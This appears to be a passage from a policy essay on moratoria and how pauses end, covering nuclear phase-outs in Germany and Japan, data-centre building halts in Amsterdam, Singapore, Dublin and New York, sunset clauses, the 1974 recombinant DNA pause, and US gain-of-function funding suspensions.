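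In the journal version of their study, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave a lower range for the cost of the phase-out, 3 to 8 billion euros a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

These totals depend on the value placed on a life. In the first version, 70 per cent of 12 billion dollars divided by 1,100 deaths is nearly 8 million dollars per death. A lower value would reduce the totals but not the number of deaths.

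A larger problem is that this cost is measured against a case in which the reactors stay open. The 2002 law would have closed many of them during the same decade, so much of the cost comes from the phase-out as a whole, not the 2011 decision. Germany might also have built fewer wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. The Ethics Commission argued that only a firm date would let companies plan their investments. But Germany could have built the same wind farms and closed coal plants first, which would have saved lives, so the order of closures is hard to defend.

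Estimates for carbon dioxide point the same way but are fairly modest. *Nuclear phase-out*, a later article, cites simulations by Brigitte Knopf and colleagues in which running the reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes. Germany emitted roughly 900 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year at the time.

Supporters of the phase-out can reply that the economists measured the wrong thing. The Ethics Commission denied that a rational assessment must multiply an accident's damage by its probability, and considered it reasonable to give catastrophes extra weight. That may justify doing more to avoid a meltdown than the expected number of deaths would suggest, but deaths from coal smoke still count. The commission itself said reactors should close once something less risky could replace them, and on the economists' evidence the replacement was often not less risky.

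### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

In Japan, households bore part of the cost through higher electricity bills. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fuel and raised their prices, but at different times and by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region and 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used hardly any nuclear power.

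The economists used those differences in three steps. They first estimated how households responded to each price rise, and found that people cut their electricity use after a month or two, most of all in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating. The economists then measured how deaths varied with temperature. Finally, they tested whether cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, and found that it did.

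Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi calculated at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so scaling up to the whole country gives more than 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), they stated that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did. That claim is missing from the published abstract but remains in the article.

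The figure of 130 leaves out people who died because of the evacuation and the years of displacement after it. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to these causes, so the gap is much narrower than the article implies. The comparison is also the wrong way to judge the shutdown, because the accident had already happened. The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident while reactors lacked the new protections, and the economists did not estimate that benefit.

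The death count has weaknesses too. Prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so expensive oil probably explains part of the increase elsewhere. The economists had no direct records of electricity use and worked from a survey of household spending that left out people living alone. To reach a national figure, they assumed that small towns responded like large cities. The count could also be too low, because it covers only deaths linked to prices and cold and omits any from the extra air pollution.

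Even a much smaller toll would matter, because the people reviewing Japan's reactors had no reason to consider it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority judges the safety of nuclear plants, and the economics ministry approved the price increases. No one body had to compare the danger of restarting a reactor with the danger of leaving it off for another winter. Germany's Ethics Commission warned against simply replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels, but it disbanded after eight weeks and had no power over which plants closed first.

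## Stopping new construction while rules are written

A planning moratorium stops new buildings but lets existing ones keep operating. This makes it milder than the shutdowns in Germany and Japan, which closed power stations that people already relied on. Local governments have long used moratoriums for housing and shops. Since 2019, several have also used them for data centres, which house computers that store files, host websites, and train and run AI models.

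The usual sequence is:

- The authority stops issuing permits for one type of building, or for one area.
- Projects that already have permits usually go ahead.
- Planners study what more building would do to roads, water or the electricity grid.
- The authority adopts permanent standards and issues permits under them.

The freeze comes before the study because developers who heard stricter rules were coming would rush to get permits under the old ones. Dutch law allows such a freeze through a preparatory decision. CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* explains that this decision stops projects that might break the new rules while officials are still writing them.

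### Tahoe-Sierra

The leading American case on such halts concerns Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada. The lake was losing its clarity because runoff from roofs and car parks fed algae. In June 1981 the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency, which the two states had created with the federal government, banned nearly all house-building and all commercial building on the most sensitive land until it had a regional plan. It missed its deadline, imposed a second, broader halt in 1983, and adopted the plan in April 1984. Together, the two halts lasted 32 months.

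Several hundred landowners sued. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in 1992 the Supreme Court had held in *Lucas* that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking. Losing such a case can be expensive for a government. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for beach lots in South Carolina before a new law stopped him from building on them. The state eventually paid him about $1.6 million and resold the lots for $785,000.

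In 2002 the Court ruled six to three against the Tahoe landowners. Dumas (2003), in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, sets out the reasoning. Land regains its value when a temporary ban ends, so judges must consider the owner's whole interest in the land, including its use in later years. If they looked only at the months of the ban, every wait for a building permit would count as a taking. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, added that requiring compensation would push officials to rush their plans or abandon moratoria.

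Courts must instead weigh the circumstances of each case, using a test from 1978. They consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. The length of a moratorium is only one factor. The Court refused to set a limit of one year, though Stevens acknowledged that longer moratoria might deserve special scepticism. The trial court had found that 32 months was a reasonable time to write the plan and that the agency had worked diligently and in good faith.

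The ruling left landowners in other cases free to argue that an authority was stalling, that a string of short moratoria amounted to a permanent ban, or that a halt served no legitimate purpose. An owner could also challenge a halt's effect on a particular plot, which the Tahoe owners had not done.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted the pause as almost six years. He included the time after California challenged the 1984 plan in court, when an injunction stopped building under it until 1987. He had a point, since it made little difference to the owners which legal document stopped them from building. A planning authority that writes faulty rules during a pause can easily prolong it.

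### Lawsuits over data centres

Developers suing over data-centre moratoria in 2026 have relied mostly on other arguments. Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' briefings, describes three cases.

Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt such a moratorium. A developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no power over zoning. The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. The developer then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

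In Chatham County, North Carolina, the dispute is about rights the developer may already have acquired. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt centre after the county confirmed in writing that its zoning allowed one. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency halt requires a current and immediate threat to the public, and that local opposition does not qualify. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the freeze.

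These arguments resemble RWE's successful case over the Biblis reactors, where the state of Hesse had held no hearing and had not shown a danger at that plant. An authority can easily prevent most of them by checking that it has the power to impose a halt, exempting projects whose owners have already relied on a permit, and publishing its evidence before it votes. If the developer was right about Hill County's powers, the county had little chance of winning, however good its reasons were.

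### Amsterdam

In the summer of 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer announced they would approve no new data centres until they had a policy. The sector had grown by 10 to 15 per cent a year for seven years, and the two councils had no way to control it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amsterdam resumes data center building* (2020). Ruigrok, who worked on Haarlemmermeer's policy, feared that the municipality would need three or four more transformer stations. "We first had to put in a stop and then make policy," Ruigrok says in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *With a straight back to the data center policy in Haarlemmermeer*.

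Both councils worked with the industry's trade association. Amsterdam's adopted its policy in December 2020, about 17 months after the halt began. It had four main rules:

- Developers could build large data centres in only four parts of the city.
- The centres' grid connections could grow by no more than 670 megavolt-amperes by 2030, an average of 67 a year. (A megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt.)
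- New centres needed a power usage effectiveness, or PUE, of 1.2. This is the total electricity a centre uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers, so lower is better. At 1.2, cooling and everything else may use 0.2 units for each unit of computing.
- Operators had to put their waste heat to use.

The limit on growth mattered more than the efficiency rule. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, saves a fifth of the electricity for the same amount of computing. If every centre in the city had done this at once, the sector's growth would have used up the saving in about two years.

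Building continued during the halt, presumably because developers already had permits. *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium* (Dutch Data Center Association, 2021) reports that operators added 51 megawatts in the Amsterdam market in 2020. It also describes signs of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to people or places the restriction does not reach. More than a third of the floor space that companies were planning in 2021 was outside the Amsterdam region. But about 29 per cent of the country's existing floor space was also outside the region, based on figures in the city's revised policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), so the shift looks modest.

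In mid-2021, at the council's request, the city began looking at ways to tighten the new policy. The grid then reached capacity. The council imposed a second freeze in November 2023 and made the restriction permanent in June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam calls the new principle "no, unless". The city refuses new centres and extensions above 2,000 square metres and 5 megavolt-amperes, apart from a few applications already under way. It expects to avoid building up to three substations, and wants the space for housing. It will reconsider the restriction in 2030, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025).

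The first pause produced rules, but they allowed growth that the grid could not support. The council could write a policy in 17 months, while strengthening a city's electricity supply takes many years.

In February 2022 the national government also announced a nine-month halt on hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, while it wrote rules for them. The permanent rule, which confines them to two areas, took effect in January 2024, almost two years later. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (2022) noted that the halt did not affect the centre Facebook was planning at Zeewolde, which had caused much of the controversy.

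### Singapore and Johor

In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry it was pausing the growth of data centres, and it stopped releasing land for them. The country has little land or energy to spare, and data centres use over 7 per cent of its electricity, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. Officials finished their review in January 2022 and invited applications for a small amount of new capacity that July, in what IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022) describes as a pilot.

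Singapore reopened to new data centres by holding a competition in which officials chose among proposals. Amsterdam had instead let anyone build who met its standards, within the overall limit. According to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022), the proposed criteria required each centre to have a capacity of 10 to 30 megawatts and a PUE of 1.3 or lower, and the government would approve three centres at most. In 2023 the government awarded 80 megawatts to four operators. A second competition, for 200 megawatts, ran until March 2026, and more capacity could be awarded to centres using green energy.

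The pause therefore lasted three years if it ended with the invitation, or four if it ended with the awards. Meanwhile, some companies looked to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* attributes this to scarce land and strict planning and environmental rules, so the moratorium was only one cause. Singapore was also the second most expensive place in the world to build a data centre in 2025, at $14.53 a watt, which suggests many companies would have gone to Johor anyway.

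How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the pause. A data centre built in Johor takes no land in Singapore and puts no direct strain on its grid. But the government also cited its climate commitments to justify the pause, and moving a data centre across a border does not eliminate its emissions.

### Dublin

In Dublin, the energy regulator and the grid operator restricted new data centres. Data centres were using about a fifth of Ireland's electricity by 2023. In 2021 the regulator told network operators to judge each application by its location and by whether the centre could generate its own power or reduce its demand when supply was tight. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until about 2028.

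The regulator replaced these arrangements in December 2025. Under the new policy, a large data centre can connect if it provides generators or batteries, on its site or nearby, that match its demand. It must also cover most of its annual electricity use with renewable power from Ireland. Because each new centre has to bring some of its own supply, the policy removes part of the problem that made Amsterdam's first policy fail. It also favours companies that can afford the generators or batteries.

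### New York's order and the legislature's bill

By May 2026, developers wanted to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts that had joined the connection queue in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. That month Governor Kathy Hochul said she was not considering a full moratorium. On 14 July she signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide halt on new hyperscale data centres. She then campaigned for re-election on it, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

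The order stops the state's environmental department from processing discretionary permits, such as wetland, air and water permits, for centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It applies to new applications and to those still incomplete on 14 July. Centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt. Meanwhile, another department must write an environmental impact statement on energy, water, air quality and the effects on local communities.

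The pause ends when that statement is finished, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the order has no fixed deadline, while another law firm, Anderson Kill, says the final statement is due within 12 months. On either reading, developers would wait longer if officials finished late.

The legislature had already passed a broader bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Campaigners had wanted a three-year halt, and the Assembly's speaker called the bill's one-year halt a compromise. The table compares the bill with the order.

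| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Centres affected | 50 megawatts and above | 20 megawatts and above |
| Length of halt | Until the study is complete | One year |
| Study | Impact statement, expected in about a year | Impact report within 18 months |
| Electricity costs | Officials will consider a fund for the grid | Large centres pay for all grid upgrades they cause |
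| Renewable power | Officials will consider requiring new clean supply | Rising quotas, starting with 33% by 2030 |

The bill's dates are odd because the study could arrive six months after permits resume. This matters less than it might because the bill already contains permanent rules, and the study would mainly inform later ones. National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* lists many of the permanent rules, including a requirement that developers pay for a public hearing.

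*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December. She had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. The bill would also fail if it reached her after the session and she did not sign it within 30 days, according to *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (Mintz, 2026). New York therefore had a halt and a study in progress, but most of the proposed redesign was in a bill that might never become law.

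### Other American attempts

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres in April 2026. Legislators had introduced proposals in at least a dozen more states by June, according to Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026). Seattle has stopped approving new sites while the city studies their effects.

Illinois has tried to write rules without stopping construction. Its POWER Act, a 638-page bill on data centres' use of water and energy, failed to pass in the spring, and talks broke down again in the autumn session. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, told a reporter that "everything" remained unresolved. Negotiators hoped to have a new text by 18 December.

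A developer in Illinois loses little by holding out, because it can keep applying for permits during the talks. In New York, a developer of a large centre has to wait, so it has more reason to accept a compromise. This is an argument for halting construction first, though New York has yet to show that it works.

### The cost to investors

Developers and building workers bear most of the immediate losses. New York's building trades unions lobbied against the legislature's bill because their members would lose jobs. Other opponents said it took decisions away from towns that wanted the investment. The Dutch association claimed that Amsterdam's sudden halt did "serious damage" by giving investors the impression that data centres were unwelcome.

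But the Dutch Data Center Association also reported that the industry "greatly benefited" from the clarity of the new rules. The share of surveyed companies that called local laws a key challenge fell from 30 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2021. Floor space in Dutch data centres grew by 14 per cent between 2019 and 2020. Growth slowed to about 4 per cent by 2023. Some of the slowdown may be a delayed effect of the halt, because a centre refused in 2019 would have taken a couple of years to build.

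A later forecast of losses is weaker evidence against moratoria. The bank ING warned that the Dutch economy could lose billions of euros because nobody could build new data centres in Amsterdam until 2035, according to NL Times' *Dutch economy faces billions in losses as Amsterdam data center expansion halts*. But ING attributed this to a full electricity grid, and lifting the city's ban would not give developers any electricity.

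Supporters of the New York bill point to household energy costs. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* says one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills. This is a good reason to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but it supports a temporary halt only if officials use the time to set those charges.

The industry has a better argument about efficiency. During a halt, people who cannot rent space in a data centre may run their own, less efficient computers instead. The Dutch government once closed 64 small computing centres and moved their work into four large ones, which cut electricity use from 235 to 128 gigawatt-hours. A halt that keeps old server rooms in use could therefore waste some of the power it is meant to save. The argument applies more to ordinary business computing than to the largest AI centres, which no office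 server room could replace.

### Whether a halt to building can govern AI

These moratoria deal mainly with land, water and electricity. New York's environmental department can refuse a permit to discharge pollution into a river, but it doesn't regulate what chatbots tell children. The state decides that through separate legislation. In November 2026 Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, a few days after vetoing a bill that would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. Neither decision depended on where data centres were built, and New Yorkers can use models that run in other states.

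Governments sometimes consider what a data centre will be used for. New York's order exempts centres that mainly serve hospitals and schools, and Singapore judged applications partly by their value to its economy. Dutch network operators can give priority for scarce grid capacity to users who serve important social goals. Officials would find these distinctions hard to enforce for long. Most centres around Amsterdam rent space to many companies, and a tenant can change what its computers do without altering the building.

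Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June. According to Mondaq, the bills would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would put pressure on companies to accept such a law.

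A Halt on construction would also favour companies that already owned large data centres. They could keep training and selling models, while newer rivals would struggle to find computing power. The established companies might then have little reason to push for the law that would end the halt. Some construction would probably move abroad too, as it did on a small scale when Singapore halted new data centres.

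A long halt would make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which could slow work on larger models. But companies would decide what to cut, and they would presumably cut the least profitable uses first, so a hospital's research project could lose computing power before an advertising system did.

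## How pauses end

How a pause ends affects who gains from delay. If it ends on a set date, opponents of the restriction can wait for that date without agreeing to anything. If it ends when a study or a law is ready, supporters gain from every month the work overruns.

Pauses end in roughly four ways, and each makes different demands on the people who set the terms:

- The restriction expires on a date. They have to guess how long the work will take and decide what rules will apply the next day.
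- Somebody declares that events have satisfied an exit condition. They have to describe a condition that people could recognise, and say who judges it.
- The authorities keep renewing the restriction. They have to decide what evidence a renewal needs, or renewal becomes routine.
- Nobody makes a decision. The pause drifts into a lasting ban, or people quietly stop observing it. The only protection is to set a deadline for the work at the start and say what happens if officials miss it.

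Outsiders get the least assurance from an exit condition when the restricted party decides whether it has been met, as when an AI company pauses its training until it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters therefore need a majority to keep the rule, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) notes that temporary statutes make up a significant part of the US Congress's work. He argues that they suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act on what little they know and must reconsider the law later.

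Sofia Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers the common objection that people cannot plan around a law that may soon disappear. She argues that laws have to keep up with society, so some temporary uncertainty may give people more certainty in the long run. Experimental laws apply a rule to certain people or places for a fixed time to test it. Ranchordás warns in *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes* (2021) that a badly designed experiment cannot show whether the rule or something else caused the result, and may treat people unequally. Stockholm's congestion trial did better than most because the city had measured traffic beforehand.

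An end date gives lawmakers an occasion for a review but does not ensure that they do it properly. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) describe the heavy use of sunset clauses in Covid-19 laws. *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, from WFD, a British body that supports parliaments, treats reviews as central to whether such clauses work. Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, required a Commons vote every six months. In September 2020 MPs debated the act for 90 minutes and could only keep or drop its temporary powers as a whole. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them.

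Politicians can also set an end date for reasons unrelated to learning. Congress set the tax cuts of 2001 to expire in 2010 largely to satisfy its own budget rules. Kysar (2011) concludes that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also argues that each expiry gives interest groups a new reason to court lawmakers.

According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, the vote on renewing a temporary rule depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply. How well the rule worked may not matter. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt), and the legislator with the deciding vote wants 6. If a pause at 10 would expire into no rules, she votes to renew it, because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is. If permanent rules at 4 are ready to replace it, she lets the pause end. In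 either case, she may have learned nothing about the technology. A government that wants a pause to end on time should therefore finish the permanent rules before the vote.

An end date can work without replacement rules if people's habits change in the meantime. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary law as a kind of nudge, with smoking bans as an example. A bar owner who expects to lose customers by banning smoking could learn during a temporary ban whether that happens, and might keep the bar smoke-free afterwards. As with technology D in the invented example, this works only if people have a usable alternative before the ban expires.

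### Switzerland's repeated renewals

In November 2005, 56 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The government paid for a research programme to fill the gaps in knowledge, and in 2012 the researchers reported finding no harm to health or the environment, though they expected little economic benefit for Swiss farmers. Parliament had already extended the moratorium once by then, and has since extended it four more times, most recently to the end of 2030.

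The research addressed safety, but many opponents had other objections. Organic farmers worried about cross-pollination, for instance, and retailers doubted that customers wanted the crops. No laboratory finding would have satisfied them, so finishing the research could not end the pause. The arrangement's one merit is that Swiss politicians have had to defend the halt in public every few years. But the halt will have lasted 25 years, so it is temporary only in form, and a seed company would be unwise to plan on its ending.

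### The recombinant DNA pause

*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies laws that expire when a condition is met by how much legal certainty they offer. The condition for ending the best-known pause in the history of science offered little such certainty.

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and had copied toad DNA inside bacteria. That July, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

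- those that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- those that joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed a pause that would last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Researchers could have argued for years about whether they had reached that point, but the letter also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the pause an informal deadline. The letter did not ask colleagues to stop putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but advised them to think carefully before doing so.

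The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that scientists universally observed it, though many protested. The nearest precedent identified in Time's *Doomsday* is from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Complying in 1974 was fairly easy because only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, nobody was selling a product that depended on them, and the wait lasted seven months.

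The meeting took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment, rather than simply voting to continue or lift the pause. Physical containment ranged from ordinary careful practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The participants recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments. Most research could therefore restart before anyone had settled how dangerous those experiments were.

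In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. NIH could revise them on the advice of a committee, without waiting for Congress. None of the feared outbreaks occurred, and the weakened bacteria survived as poorly as their designers had hoped. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary precautions. This is a good example of what Collingridge called a corrigible decision, because the first rules could be loosened easily once they proved too strict. The guidelines have lasted half a century, but in August 2026 NIH (2026) published a draft policy to replace them, which would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

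### Who was missing at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had invited a few lawyers and journalists but kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also criticises their motives, citing participants who feared that Congress would pass strict laws if they failed to agree.

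A wider agenda would probably have prevented an agreement in four days, and wanting to avoid legislation does not make the scientists' rules bad. But nobody took up the other questions while the work was stopped, and that is a fairer criticism. When Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped found Genentech in 1976 to make products with the new technique, the scientists had rules for containing bacteria but had not discussed who should own the results. The guidelines also did not bind private companies.

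Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say through a local pause. In July 1976 the city council persuaded Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local people from outside the field to study them. The board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Involving the public took about seven months, as long as the scientists' own moratorium. But the review dealt mainly with laboratory safety, which a city council could control, and left the larger questions about genetic engineering open.

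### The gain-of-function funding pause

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries governments may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Supporters say it helps people prepare for pandemics, while critics fear it could start one. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such work on bird flu for 60 days, after two groups had produced strains that could spread through the air between ferrets. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

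On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. (SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The government required researchers already working under its contracts to stop and asked those with grants to pause voluntarily.

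NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge. Some had little to do with the experiments that had caused the alarm. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) describes how the pause disrupted efforts to develop a small laboratory animal that could catch MERS, which researchers needed to study the disease. The government's rules allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The list eventually grew to 21 projects, and NIH exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The exemptions made the pause narrower and more defensible, but the need for so many suggests that officials had made it too broad.

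The exit condition was clearer than the one in 1974. The pause would end when the government adopted a policy for funding this research, after advice from a national biosecurity board and two public symposia. The U.S. government (2014) planned for this to take 12 months, but it took 38. The biosecurity board made its final recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued general guidance in January 2017, and the health department published its framework that December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the day the framework came out.

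The government thus replaced the halt with a review process. A panel of experts would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal that might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and the health department would then decide whether to fund it (BioCentury, *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research*, 2017). The journalist Talha Burki reported that, despite the pause, scientists were still split over the benefits and risks.

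The health department, HHS, lists only four projects that went through this review. Two of them passed scientific review in 2013, lost their funding for gain-of-function work during the pause, and went to the new panel in 2018. The department did not announce their approval, and the public learned of it from a journalist in 2019.

Critics objected that the department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret, and that the agency wanting to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review. Very few projects may have met the definition, but outsiders could not check this without knowing which proposals the agency had chosen not to refer.

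### The second suspension, from 2025

In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy covering more pathogens. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accused researchers of using subjective interpretations of earlier rules to evade oversight.

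The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. It splits the suspended research into two groups:

- Federal funders may no longer support "dangerous" research, meaning work that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, one of seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. For these projects the pause has become a ban, though the government must review the policy at least every four years.
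- Research that could potentially have such an outcome may go ahead if a single independent body first confirms that it stays on the right side of the line. The body should normally report to the funder within 90 days.

Some provisions respond to complaints about the 2017 process. The independent body must name its members and publish its recommendations every year, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say the rules don't apply to them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not bind institutions that receive no federal money, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

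Publishing the policy did not end the suspension either. It continues until funding agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. In late July, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects remained paused. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one section (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027), so scientists waiting to restart their work may not know which applies.

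The wording also drew criticism. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague language would make it harder to tell what the government would fund. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls for defined, objective criteria. But Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* welcomes the flexible second category, because no list could anticipate everything biologists will do.

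He is probably right about lists, but the more flexible policy still relies heavily on the subjective judgement that the White House had complained about. It counts research as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a different worry, that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Nobody can test that claim quickly, since the loss would appear only when a vaccine or a warning came too late.

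### Europe's unofficial halt on modified crops

European governments approved no new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though they never formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. EU law still required officials to decide on applications, so companies kept submitting them and waiting.

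The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU's labelling and tracing rules took full effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for sale as food. Both the new rules and the trade dispute favoured resuming approvals, so it is hard to say which ended the halt.

The EU's lawyers argued that no moratorium had existed. In 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay" in approving products. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it considered. It did not decide whether modified foods were safe, and it left room for governments to suspend approvals while they assessed new scientific evidence. But it did not accept that writing a better law justified leaving applications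 undecided under the existing one.

This ruling shows the risk to governments of stalling instead of deciding. An announced pause has reasons and an end that a court can examine, as the Tahoe planners' moratoria did. Officials who deny that they are pausing have trouble defending how long the pause lasts.

The end of the halt also changed less than the American exporters had hoped. Approvals resumed mainly for imported food and animal feed. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban the growing of modified crops for reasons other than safety, and 17 did so throughout their territory. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

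### New York's fracking review

In July 2008 New York's governor, David Paterson, told the state's environmental department to study high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release gas from rock. The department would issue no fracking permits until it had updated a 1992 environmental impact statement. Hochul's 2026 data-centre order also relies on such a statement.

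The first draft, in 2009, set out the precautions drillers would have to take. Thousands of people objected, and in 2010 Paterson ordered a revision. The 2011 revision still proposed to allow drilling, except in the areas that supply drinking water to New York City and Syracuse. In September 2012 the department asked the state's health commissioner for a separate review, and the study stalled while he worked on it.

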